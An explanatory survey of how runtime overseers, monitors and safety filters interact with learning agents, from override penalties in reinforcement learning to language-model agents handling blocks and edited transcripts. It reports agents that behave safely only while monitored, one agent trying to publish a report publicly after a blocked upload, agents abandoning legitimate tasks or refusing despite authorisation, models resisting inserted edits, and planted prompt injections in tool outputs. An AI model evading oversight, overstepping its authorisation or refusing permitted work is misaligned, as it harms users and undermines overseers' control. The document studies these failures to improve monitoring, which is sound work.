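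This last step works only if every state offers at least one action the overseer would allow. Suppose an agent can earn 1 point by entering a corridor where the overseer will flag every action, or earn nothing by staying out. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1, entering is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the agent enters and relies on the overseer to stop it. Without the overseer, it fails every time. A larger penalty would solve this case, but discounting weakens later penalties. If the override came 50 steps after the reward, even a penalty of 190 would be too small.

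SAILR's comparison with the backup policy guarantees at least one allowed action in every state, because the least risky action is never riskier than the backup's choice. Simpler rules may not guarantee this. In one experiment, a simulated two-legged runner had to keep part of its body within a certain range of heights. An overseer that looked one step ahead prevented every violation during training, but the agents consistently left the range once the overseer was removed. Agents trained with an overseer that planned 16 steps ahead were consistently safe without it.

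Wagener and colleagues think that the one-step rule sometimes detected danger only when no allowed action remained. Larger penalties made agents trained under this rule safer but reduced their reward. With the longer planning horizon, any penalty above zero was enough. A perfect safety record under an overseer is therefore poor evidence that the agent will be safe without it.

### When avoiding overrides isn't enough

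SAILR's agent still receives a reward for doing its task. Pronovost and colleagues studied the harder case in which the only feedback is an emergency stop. Many policies can avoid being stopped without doing anything useful. In a simulated moon landing, the overseer stopped the lander if it descended too fast near the ground, so an agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground.

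Their method, RIFT, starts from an existing policy π₀, such as one cloned from demonstrations, and changes it only as far as the overrides require. At each step it maximises

−φ(s,a) − ω D(π‖π₀)

plus the discounted value of later steps. Here φ is the probability of an override, D is the KL divergence between the new policy's choices and the old one's, and ω is a small weight. The existing policy supplies information about the task that the stops leave out.

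Pronovost and colleagues tested the trained agents without the overseer. After training with one of the overseers, which was based on the estimated quality of each action, RIFT landed successfully in 99% of runs, compared with 62% for the method that only avoided stops. When the stops came 32 steps late during training, RIFT still succeeded in 99% of runs, but the other method succeeded in only 1%.

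In a later experiment, the overseer's rule overlapped with expert behaviour, so that it stopped descents at speeds the expert used. RIFT still learned to land, but more slowly than either the expert or the original policy. Some agents circled back for a second attempt if the first failed, which neither the expert nor the original policy had done. An overseer can therefore be too strict without preventing the agent from learning the task, at least if another way of doing it remains. But the agent adapts to the overseer's rule even where the rule conflicts with expert behaviour.

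The agent can also fail in ways the rule doesn't cover. When the overseer watched only horizontal motion, some RIFT agents crashed into the ground. RIFT also depends on a useful starting policy. When Pronovost and colleagues started from a policy trained only to avoid stops, which succeeded in nearly half its runs, RIFT hardly improved it. All of these tests used simulated overseers, so they don't show how well RIFT works with people.

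### No practice after an override

Ending an episode at an override also removes everything that would have come afterwards. The agent learns to avoid triggering overrides but gets no practice in continuing after one.

False alarms make this loss worse because they also end episodes that were going well. If false alarms are equally likely at every step and would interrupt 99% of full-length runs, only 10% of runs get halfway. At that false-alarm rate, RIFT's success fell to 61%. Missed alarms weaken the signal but let the agent see the rest of the task. When the overseer missed 99% of the steps that should have triggered a stop, success was still 95%.

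The way the learning algorithm treats the end of an episode matters too. If it treats an override as the true end of the task, the agent loses all future value there, which acts as a hidden penalty. Pronovost and colleagues found that this alone made agents avoid overrides at any cost, even with the explicit penalty set to zero, and their success rate collapsed. They therefore train the value estimate towards

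−e + γV(s′)

where e is 1 if an override happened and 0 otherwise, and s′ is the next state. This removes the hidden penalty, but the agent still has no record of what happens after s′. The estimate V(s′) has to come from other runs that reached similar states, if there were any.

An agent trained this way may handle overrides badly even if it rarely triggers them. If it triggers one in 1% of runs, then in about 100 of every 10,000 runs it will have to continue from a state it never practised, assuming the deployed overseer hands back control. SAILR's guarantee for an agent working alone counts every run that would have triggered an override as a failure, but it doesn't give the agent a way to recover.

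A developer can keep the penalty and let the episode continue. The filter used by Yang and colleagues corrects a single action and penalises the agent for it without ending the episode, so the agent practises in the states that follow. Pronovost and colleagues suggest that if an expert takes over after a stop, developers can add the expert's steps to the training data. Those steps would show the agent how the expert recovers, but the agent would get its own practice only if the expert handed back control before the episode ended.

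## Does a monitor stay accurate once its alarms change what happens?

A monitor trained only on runs without an overseer has to extrapolate in the states that follow an override, and an alarm threshold chosen from those runs may not suit those states either.

Collecting runs with overrides fills that gap. But once the overseer blocks an action, nobody finds out what the action would have done, so an ordinary log doesn't show whether the alarm was necessary.

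### More errors after an override

In the earlier two-state illustration, the agent spends 3.8% of its time in the post-override state if it recovers quickly and 28.6% if it recovers slowly. Suppose the monitor is wrong on 1% of steps in the normal state, which its training data covered, and on 20% of steps in the post-override state, which they didn't. If p is the share of time in the post-override state, the overall error rate is

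0.01(1 − p) + 0.20p

The monitor's error rate is 1.7% for the agent that recovers quickly and 6.4% for the one that recovers slowly. A test on runs without overrides would give 1% for both. The error rate therefore depends on the agent as well as the monitor.

This calculation treats the agent's speed of recovery as fixed, but false alarms can slow it down. Suppose the agent needs k steps in a row without interference to return to normal, and s is the chance that a step passes without a false alarm. The average time to return is

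(1 − s^k) / ((1 − s) s^k)

With k = 10 and a 1% chance of a false alarm per step, the agent returns to the normal state after 10.6 steps on average. With a 20% chance, it takes 41.6 steps, because a false alarm interrupts 89% of its attempts. If the agent spends an average of 50 steps in the normal state between visits to the post-override state, its share of time in the post-override state rises from 17% to 45%, and the monitor's overall error rate reaches 9.6%. A fallback that leads back to familiar states would reduce this harm.

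Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, argue that engineers should check whether a system is about to break a safety rule rather than whether its inputs look unusual, because the system can often cope with unusual inputs. A detector of unusual inputs seems especially likely to keep raising alarms after an override, which may leave the system in an unusual state. Lin and Lee add that a safety monitor must also perform well under distribution shift.

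### Outcomes that nobody observes

Statisticians call the missing outcomes of blocked actions a selective-labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have returned to court or committed another crime.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) formally defines selectively labeled data. Each case has a true label Y* and a decision D. The data contain Y* if D = 1 and a blank if D = 0. For an overseer, D = 1 means it let the action through, and Y* is whether the action would lead to a failure if allowed.

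Suppose a log contains 10,000 proposed actions. The overseer blocked 200 and allowed 9,800, and ten of the allowed actions led to accidents. The monitor therefore missed at least ten dangerous actions, but its false alarms could number anywhere from 0 to 200. The share of dangerous actions it caught could be anywhere from 0%, if none of the blocked actions were dangerous, to 95% (200 out of 210), if all of them were.

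Even the count of misses may be too low. If the overseer lets a dangerous action through but intervenes two steps later, the log may show no accident.

Leaving blocked actions out of a monitor's evaluation can bias the results, because the remaining cases aren't a random sample. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses this problem for predictions of patients' neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which outcomes doctors can observe. It uses standard accuracy measures when a patient's outcome is known and expert judgements of what would have happened when it isn't. Reviewers could similarly judge what a blocked action would have done, although they may be wrong.

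Statistical corrections for missing outcomes usually require every case to have some chance of being observed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this is rarely realistic, because people consistently block some kinds of case. A model trained on the observed outcomes then has to extrapolate to the blocked cases. An overseer that blocks every action above a fixed threshold creates the same problem. It could let through a random 5% of flagged actions and count each one twenty times, but not where such an action might injure someone. In a simulator, a developer can instead replay the run without the override, as *RESCUE* (2026) does to test whether alarms are worth acting on.

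Many evaluations avoid the problem by using recordings of runs in which nobody intervened. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) replays recorded actions of language-model agents and notes when a monitor would have intervened. At one threshold, the monitor caught 11.3% of failures with no false alarms. At a lower one, it caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. Because an alarm can't change a recording, it can be checked against what happened in the run, but the results don't show how the monitor would perform after an override. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), which scores a robot monitor retrospectively, states that it tests neither a supervisor nor a fallback.

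Recordings made without overrides include the outcome of every action the agent chose, but none of the states that follow an override. Those states appear only in recordings made with overrides, which lack the outcomes of the blocked actions.

### Setting an alarm threshold from past runs

Conformal calibration is a method for choosing an alarm threshold with a stated error rate. Suppose a developer has K past runs that went well and notes the highest alarm score in each. To limit false alarms to a share ε of such runs, the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position

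⌈(K + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and ε = 0.05, this is the 95th score. If the next run also goes well, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold.

This works even if the scores are poor at detecting danger, although the monitor will then miss many failures. It requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new runs is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions meet this requirement, but successive steps of one run generally don't, so the developer takes a single score from each run.

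A monitored run is identical to an unsupervised run until the first alarm, so a threshold set on unsupervised runs still limits the chance that a good run has any false alarm. Once the overseer hands back control, the scores come from post-override states, and the limit doesn't cover later alarms.

Lin and Lee describe a monitor that uses adaptive conformal prediction, which keeps adjusting its error allowance as new results arrive. The method can maintain a stated average error rate under any distribution shift, although errors may still cluster just after a change. It depends on checking predictions against outcomes. Their monitor can do this because it predicts the system's path and can compare it with the actual path moments later. A monitor that predicts an action's effect and then blocks the action can't check that prediction.

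### Calibrating with the fallback switched on

Some overseers change an agent's behaviour even before an alarm. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) studied one for a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway, in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images. It learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, so darkness, rain or snow can make its estimates badly wrong. The fallback is to brake to a stop.

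Braking is safe only if the aircraft can stop before it leaves the runway. The controller therefore chooses each action so that a safe stop remains possible. These choices can alter the aircraft's path even on a run with no alarm, so calibration runs with an ordinary controller could come from a different distribution than runs with this one.

Sinha and colleagues collected 100 calibration runs with their own controller and with the fallback active. A supervisor with access to the aircraft's true position triggered the fallback at the first fault, which they defined as an estimate wrong by more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees. At that moment they recorded the monitor's score, which measures how unusual the camera image is. In deployment, the monitor has only this score and compares it with the scores from the calibration faults.

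They proved that, if a fault occurs, the probability that the monitor fails to raise an alarm by the first fault is at most

δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV

The developer chooses the level δ, and n is the number of calibration runs with a fault. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distribution of conditions at the first fault differs between calibration and deployment. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With δ = 0.07, n = 30 and TV = 0, the limit is about 10%. If calibration with a different controller raised TV to 0.1, the limit would double to about 20%.

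The TV term disappears if the environment's distribution stays the same and the developer collects calibration runs as Sinha and colleagues did. Their supervisor never acts before the first fault, so a calibration run and a deployed run with no alarm so far proceed the same way up to that point.

In 900 test runs, the rate of missed faults stayed within the limit at every setting. With the limit at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway.

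The guarantee doesn't cover false alarms. In the tests, the monitor almost never stopped an aircraft that had no fault, even with the limit at 5%. But a fault doesn't always cause an accident. Sinha and colleagues simulated the stopped runs again without the fallback and found that over 80% would have failed. The other stops, fewer than a fifth, were false alarms in the sense that the run would have gone well anyway, which no one could have learned from a real aircraft's log.

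The guarantee also ends at the first alarm, because the system has no way to resume normal operation. If the aircraft could start taxiing again, the developer would need calibration runs that included restarts.

### When a safety margin changes the data behind it

If an overseer's settings affect each whole run, recalibrating them changes the runs again. Perdomo and colleagues developed a general theory of this problem in 2020, called performative prediction. The theory covers models whose use changes the data they later encounter.

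Let D(θ) be the distribution of the data while model θ is in use. A model θ* is performatively stable if, among all models θ, it has the lowest average loss on the data that its own use produces:

θ* = argmin_θ E_D(θ*) [loss(θ)]

Retraining a stable model on the data its use produces gives the same model again. Another model might still do better overall, because using it might produce data that are easier to predict.

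As Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, restate the main result, repeated retraining converges to a stable model if

kβ/m < 1

Here k limits how far the data shift when the model changes, β limits how much the slope of the loss changes with the data, and m is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most kβ/m. If this ratio is 0.5, five rounds reduce the distance to at most 1/32 of its starting value.

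*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) applied the idea to simulated cars that react to one another. A car predicts where the others will be over the next ten steps and keeps a margin from each predicted position, meant to cover the prediction error with a stated probability. But a new margin changes how the car drives, and the other cars respond, which changes the prediction errors. The margin restricts the car's choices much as a safety filter would, although nobody overrides an action.

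Their procedure looks for a margin that remains valid after the other cars have reacted to it:

1. Start with no margin.
2. Drive 250 runs with the current margin.
3. Find the largest prediction error in each run, separately for each of the ten steps ahead, and use these errors to calculate a conformal threshold q̂ for each step.
4. Move the margin most of the way to the threshold, using q_new = (1 − w)q + wq̂, with w at 0.8 or 0.9.
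5. Repeat until the margin barely changes.

Binny and Dixit prove that the process converges if the product of two sensitivities is below 1. One measures how strongly the threshold responds to a change in the runs, and the other how strongly the runs respond to a change in the margin.

They compared this with calibrating the margin once, on 1,000 runs. In a test with two cars, the other car's position was supposed to fall outside the margin at most 15% of the time, but with the one-off margin it did so only 0.30% of the time. The margin was much too wide, and some runs ended in deadlock. The car reached its goal safely in 90.5% of 200 test runs, compared with 96.5% after four rounds of recalibration.

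In a test with three cars that all used margins, the one-off calibration was too lenient instead. Positions fell outside the margin 40.40% of the time, compared with a target of 10%. A developer therefore can't assume which way a monitor will err if it was calibrated without its own effects.

The table shows how often positions fell outside the margin after each round. In one version of the procedure, Binny and Dixit also retrained the model that predicts the other cars' paths.

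| Round | Two cars, margin only | Two cars, margin and predictor | Three cars, margin only | Three cars, margin and predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20% | 16.00% | 40.90% | 71.25% |
| 2 | 16.60% | 5.90% | 9.78% | 26.80% |
| 3 | 12.25% | 3.00% | 11.90% | 12.25% |
| 4 | 12.35% | 4.10% | 11.03% | 7.10% |

With three cars, recalibrating only the margin ended slightly above the 10% target and succeeded 87.5% of the time, no better than one-off calibration at 88.5%. Retraining the predictor as well raised success to 97.0%.

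When Binny and Dixit continued the margin-only version beyond its stopping point with three cars, the margins began to swing again. They concluded that the stable point was unstable, meaning that small departures from it grow. For example, a margin 10 cm too wide might lead to one 12 cm too narrow, then one 14.4 cm too wide. Smoothing can stabilize some procedures like this. Moving only 80% of the way to each new margin would turn the first 10 cm error into a 7.6 cm error in the other direction, and the swings would shrink. In the experiment, the swings were smaller with more smoothing, but smoothing didn't remove them.

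### Retraining when blocked outcomes are missing

Binny and Dixit could observe every prediction error because they compared predicted positions with actual ones. A monitor that learns from its own decisions may not observe all of its errors. Valdrighi and colleagues show that retraining can go badly in that case, even if the model doesn't affect people's behaviour.

Their example can be read as a lender with two types of applicant, 90% with x = −1 and 10% with x = 1. All of them would repay. The lender estimates the probability of repayment as 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ is between 0 and some maximum B, and lends if θx is at least 0. If the lender has outcomes for every applicant, the best θ is 0, so it accepts everyone.

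But if θ starts above 0, the lender rejects the larger group and sees only the smaller group's repayments. Retraining on those repayments pushes θ up to B, so the model becomes as confident as it can be that the larger group won't repay. B can be any size, so the error can be arbitrarily large. A monitor that blocks a harmless action and retrains only on the actions it let through could likewise become increasingly confident in its false alarms.

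Valdrighi and colleagues propose setting lower and upper limits, l and u, on the probability of a good outcome in each rejected case, then training against a cautious estimate of the worst case within those limits. For a common type of linear model, one round of this training gives a result within

(R/m) E[(1 − O)(u − l)]

of the result with all outcomes visible. R is the largest size of an input, and O is 1 if the outcome is visible and 0 if it isn't. If the overseer blocks 10% of actions and the limits are 0.5 apart, the average is 0.05. Blocking only 2% of actions lowers it to 0.01. In a simulation of lending, the method closely matched retraining with every outcome visible. A developer still needs a credible source for the limits, such as earlier cases that the overseer let through.

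### Retraining the monitor and the policy together

An alarm can also be a reason to retrain both the monitor and the policy. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, using a monitor that needs no calibration runs. A barrier certificate is a function B(x) that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average doesn't rise from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, a run that starts in state x₀ stays safe with probability at least 1 − B(x₀). A neural network can learn such a function from samples, but the learned function may be wrong in some states or become invalid if the world changes.

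The monitor works like a gambler who starts with a stake M of 1 and bets that B will rise:

M_(t+1) = M_t (1 + λ_t [B(x_(t+1)) − B(x_t)])

The size of the bet, λ_t, is at least 0, depends only on past steps and is small enough that M can't become negative. If the certificate is valid, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20. The method doesn't require exchangeability, but the policy and the certificate must stay fixed during the run, which ends at the alarm.

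Under this guarantee, an alarm is false only if it occurs while the certificate is valid. In one simulated system with an added disturbance, the monitor raised an alarm in 47.27% of runs, but none of the runs became unsafe. The alarms were correct because the certificate no longer held, but stopping those runs would have been unnecessary.

Cao and colleagues also tested a simulated oscillator with an invalid certificate and a simulated robot arm with six kinds of fault, such as rotated movement commands. The oscillator results cover a million runs, and the robot results cover 180.

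| Result | No stop | Stop at alarm | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, unsafe runs | 42.88% | 22.69% | 0.04% |
| Robot, unsafe runs | 46.11% | 10.56% | 0.56% |
| Robot, tasks completed | 6.67% | 5.56% | 56.11% |

For the oscillator, Cao and colleagues retrained the barrier and the policy together. The barrier is a certificate that describes what happens under a particular policy, so changing the policy can make it invalid. After retraining, no run raised an alarm. They didn't report retraining only one of the two on this system, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

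For the robot, they updated only the policy, by fitting a correction to its movement commands. The barrier, which still came from runs without faults, raised an alarm in 33 of the 180 runs after the update, although only one run became unsafe.

The robot experiment also shows that stopping a run early can leave too little data for a good correction. Cao and colleagues fitted each correction to runs that ended at an alarm or when the arm left its safe area. For these tests, they lowered the alarm threshold early in the run, which made alarms come sooner but raised the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. On a task with a bowl, under two of the rotation faults, alarms came after only 23 to 38 steps. The corrections used 94 and 85 recorded steps, and the robot completed the task in 1 of 20 runs. With the standard threshold, the corrections used 141 and 115 steps, and the robot succeeded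 in 16 of 20.

Across all tasks, the standard threshold raised the completion rate after retraining from 56.11% to 62.22%. But before retraining, 22.22% of runs became unsafe despite the stop, compared with 10.56% for the earlier alarms. Longer recordings didn't always help. On the bowl task with a different rotation, increasing the data from 197 to 733 steps lowered successes from 10 out of 10 to 8. A developer with a simulator could collect the retraining data there with later alarms and keep the earlier alarms for the real robot.

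## How do language-model agents behave after a block or an edited history?

When an overseer blocks a language-model agent's command, the agent continues from a new state even if the files and accounts it works on are unchanged. This is because its state includes the history of its run, which now contains the blocked command and a refusal. By contrast, stopping a robot arm leaves the arm in a different physical position.

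### The transcript as part of the state

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, define this history, the transcript, before step t as

H_(t−1) = ⟨Q, (p_1, a_1, o_1), …, (p_(t−1), a_(t−1), o_(t−1))⟩

Q is the user's task. At each step, p is the agent's plan, a is its action (usually a call to a tool such as a search engine or file editor), and o is what the tool returns.

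A language-model agent usually has no memory of a run beyond the conversation text it receives. Anthropic's API is stateless by default, so the developer's software resends the whole conversation with every request. The earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude, Anthropic's model, so an overseer can change the agent's record of its past by editing the text.

The full state is the pair (w, H), where w is the condition of the outside world and H is the agent's history. A block leaves w unchanged but adds a denial to H. A replacement usually changes both, and the overseer can either record it openly in H or write it in as though the agent had chosen it. How unfamiliar the new text is depends on the model's training. A model trained on many permission errors may handle a denial well, while one trained only on runs without errors has no examples to draw on.

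In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, a blocked action never runs. The agent receives brief feedback, which changes its input, and proposes another action from the same screen, up to a fixed number of retries.

Sun and colleagues' system shows the agent feedback about a block only while the agent revises its plan. The transcript then keeps the version that the guard allowed and its result, so later steps start with no trace of the block. The drawback is that the agent may therefore propose the same forbidden action again.

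A notice can change an agent's behaviour even if it blocks nothing. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice denying access to AI agents but did not block them. Agents running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, stopped and reported the notice, even when told in their instructions that the owner had authorised the check.

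### A deployed design

Claude Code has an automatic overseer called auto mode. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design. Low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, go ahead without review. A language-model classifier reviews the rest, including most shell commands and web requests.

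The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking, then a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The two stages together also let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised.

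After a block, the agent receives the reason as a tool result, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system turns to the user. If no user is available, the process ends.

A harmless session that reaches either of these limits has probably run into the same mistake several times. If false alarms were independent, 100 harmless calls would have a 33% chance of producing at least one, but any given three calls would all trigger one only about once in 16 million times, and 20 false alarms would take around 5,000 calls. Repeated mistakes can happen because, by default, the classifier treats little beyond the user's current code repository as trusted. Anthropic advises organisations in its configuration guide to list their own storage and websites so that the classifier stops blocking routine internal work.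 Until they do, an agent that needs the company's storage may face the same block however it rewrites the command.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that after a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for approval. In one internal case, a report failed to upload to a company drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. At Gusto, a customer, about 10% of sessions included at least one denial. These examples show that recovery is possible, but Anthropic gives no recovery rate and no comparison of task success after a block.

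### Whether an explanation helps

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do after an overseer denies a tool call. The overseer checks each call against rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They tested it on 278 simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms, using five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model attempted every task without an overseer, with one that reported only that a call had not run, and with one that also named the broken rule and gave a hint.

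| Result | No overseer | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | none | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions denied | none | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions recovered | not applicable | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Denials followed by the same call, denied again | not applicable | 30% | 22% |
| Tasks solved | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

An agent recovered if it met the missing requirement, such as asking the customer to confirm, and then carried out the action. Feedback made recoveries more common (p = 0.02). It also made every model except the smallest less likely to repeat a denied call. The smallest model repeated the call after 22% of denials with or without feedback.

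In more than half of the 1,613 cases where a call broke a rule, the agent was right not to carry out the same call later, so the low recovery rates don't mean that agents mishandled more than 90% of denials. Of these calls, 344 had no fix because the action was already done or the rules didn't allow it at all. Another 534 were to tools that belonged to the customer rather than the agent.

The rise in solved tasks from 68.9% to 70.9% was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The 14 extra recoveries in 1,390 runs would account for only about one percentage point of the rise, even if each had turned a failure into a success. Feedback might also have helped by reducing wasted steps, but much of the difference could be chance. Each model attempted each task once per condition, with a simulated customer whose replies varied, so two runs could diverge before any denial. The largest model solved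 fewer tasks with feedback (71.2%) than with bare denials (75.9%). But in 35 of the 43 tasks that it solved only with bare denials, the run with feedback had no denial.

Most recovered actions came from successful runs, 26 of 34 with bare denials and 35 of 48 with feedback. In both conditions, agents solved the task in about 35% of runs that had a denial but no recovery. Recovery may have helped agents succeed, but tasks that allow recovery may also be easier.

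Agents may repeat calls after a denial for reasons other than being in an unfamiliar state. A bare denial gives an agent very little information, and the feedback changed both the wording of the transcript and the information in it. Agents also repeat calls when nothing blocks them. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists repeated calls to the same unsuitable tool among five types of failure in ordinary agent runs.

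### Stalling

An agent that keeps proposing blocked calls can use up all its allowed steps. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) call this stalling in *MENTOR* and found it to be the most common failure under the other shields they tested. In one task, a user asked for a business-class seat on a short flight, but the company's travel manual allowed only economy. A rule-based shield called AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and five runs ended with no flight booked.

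The overseer can also cause stalling. DynaGuard, which uses a language model as its judge, blocked 50 calls in a row by the model Gemma 4, including simple searches for flights. The judge required the agent to get the user's confirmation first, although the manual required this only for changes to a booking. The judge also saw only the calls that had run, so it couldn't take the growing list of blocked calls into account. Even a better-trained agent would have had to get past the mistaken overseer to finish this task.

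When MENTOR blocks an agent's call, it suggests a specific call that the rules allow. It gets these rules by translating a written manual into formal constraints on the order of steps and the values the agent may use. If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the booking, quotes the rule and supplies the distance check with the right cities filled in. If the agent asks for business class, MENTOR suggests the same booking in economy.

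Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs succeeded. By this strict measure, an agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs would pass about 59% of tasks. The table shows the results for Gemma 4 on two sets of tasks, with standard errors of about 5 to 7 points.

| Overseer | Software operations | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 16% |
| AgentSpec | 62% | 19% |
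| Progent | 47% | 21% |
| DynaGuard | 28% | 19% |
| MENTOR | 72% | 40% |

MENTOR's lead over AgentSpec on the operations tasks could be due to chance, but its lead on the retail tasks is clearer. MENTOR also improved two proprietary models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, by 3 to 27 points on four sets of tasks.

The suggested calls probably explain only part of these gains. MENTOR also reminds the agent of unfinished duties after successful calls, and it prevents the agent from ending the task early until the number of calls reaches a limit. A test with the same reminders but no suggestions after a block would show how much the suggestions contribute.

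A second version of MENTOR acts before the agent has finished writing a tool call. It removes words that could lead only to a forbidden tool and makes useful tools more likely, so fewer denials should reach the transcript. With Llama 3.1, a small model that sometimes failed to act on written advice, this version raised success from roughly 5–20% to 30–60% on the main benchmark. On a separate set of banking tasks, however, written advice worked better for the same model, with 76% success compared with 43% for the second version.

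### Giving up the whole task

Some agents abandon legitimate work along with the blocked action. Sun and colleagues studied tasks in which an attacker had planted an instruction in a tool's output. The agent should ignore that instruction and finish what the user asked for.

With no guard, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the user's task in 36.4% of cases. With ToolSafe, a guard that responds to risky calls with a general hint to try safer ones, it completed 10.2% and had a refusal rate of 91.7%. Sun and colleagues' own guard can also tell the agent to revise its plan, and explains which part to drop and which to keep. With this guard, the agent completed 81.3% of the tasks. Attack success rates were similar, at 4.7% with ToolSafe and 6.1% with Sun and colleagues' guard.

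To check whether the surrounding software explained the difference, Sun and colleagues put ToolSafe's guard model into their own system. The agent then completed 13.2% of the tasks, so most of the improvement came from the guard model and its feedback. The two guard models had different training, so their verdicts may have differed as well as their explanations.

### When earlier turns aren't the model's own

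After a block, the transcript shows that someone intervened, but a silent replacement leaves the agent with a past action or message it didn't choose. Developers do something similar when they write the beginning of a model's reply, called a prefill, and let the model continue. Anthropic's interface accepts prefills for only some models.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell that someone has tampered with their earlier output. In its most controlled comparison, 14 models read 2,772 items based on existing conversations, some with the original assistant turn and others with a replacement from a different source. The conversations came from public collections, so even the original turns were not the tested model's own. The test therefore measured how well a model could spot a turn that didn't belong, which is slightly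 different from recognising its own writing.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.80. Here, AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen replacement a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen original, so Opus 4.6 would rank one pair in five incorrectly. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

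These scores came from asking the models directly. When Wang and colleagues instead asked them to continue a conversation, the models almost never remarked on a replaced turn, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. A model that doesn't mention an edit may still be able to detect it, so silence is weak evidence that an override went unnoticed.

Models relied heavily on superficial clues to recognize their own agent transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 identified its own runs well on software tasks but was close to chance on chat logs, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some models were more likely to claim a run as their own if it had succeeded. The testing software had also inserted hidden formatting tags into GPT-5.2's messages, and removing them substantially changed the models' answers. Formatting could similarly reveal an overseer's replacement action, and an agent might disown its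 own action because it had failed.

### Noticing an edit and resisting it

Wang and colleagues also distinguished detection from resistance, which they define as the model returning to its normal position. They asked about everyday choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for one option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn.

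When the inserted text opposed its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected it in 9–35% of cases, depending on where the text was inserted, and never flagged an untouched reply. Across all the models, detection and resistance were almost unrelated (correlation 0.08). After an edited earlier turn, Opus 4.5 resisted without detecting the edit in 28% of cases, and detected it but went along with it in 4%. When the start of its answer was edited instead, these figures were 12% and 28% respectively.

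Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models more likely to detect it but had little consistent effect on resistance. Every model was much more likely to resist inserted reasoning that opposed its preference. This suggests that an agent might undo an override without noticing it. For example, if an overseer replaced "delete the file" with "archive the file", the agent might still try to delete the file because it favoured deletion. Experiments on harmless preferences can't show how often this would happen in real tasks.

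### How foreign text affects a model's certainty

A model can also react to unfamiliar text without either detecting or resisting it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how certain models were about the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Their measure was entropy:

H = −Σ_v p_v log p_v

where p_v is the probability of token v. (This H is a number, not the transcript.) Entropy is 0 if the model is certain. It is about 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and about 0.06 if one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%.

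Five models answered the same 20 prompts, then each model read all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest entropy when reading its own answers. This can't be just because one model writes more predictable text, since all five models would then have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

G. and Lindsey report that entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. At around 70 billion parameters, the gap was 0.1 to 0.4. A version of Llama trained only to predict text, and not further trained as an assistant, showed almost no difference between its own text and other text.

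Part of the explanation seems to be surprise. If a model gave a token probability p before reading it, the token's surprise is S = −log p. G. and Lindsey added single tokens to a fixed text and found that the change in entropy roughly followed

ΔH/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

where a and β are fitted constants. When a model samples from its own predictions, the average surprise equals H, so the first term averages zero. Another author's text tends to contain tokens that the model thought unlikely, which makes the term positive and pushes entropy up. To test for a causal link, they altered Llama's internal representation of surprise. Increasing it raised entropy, and reducing it lowered entropy.

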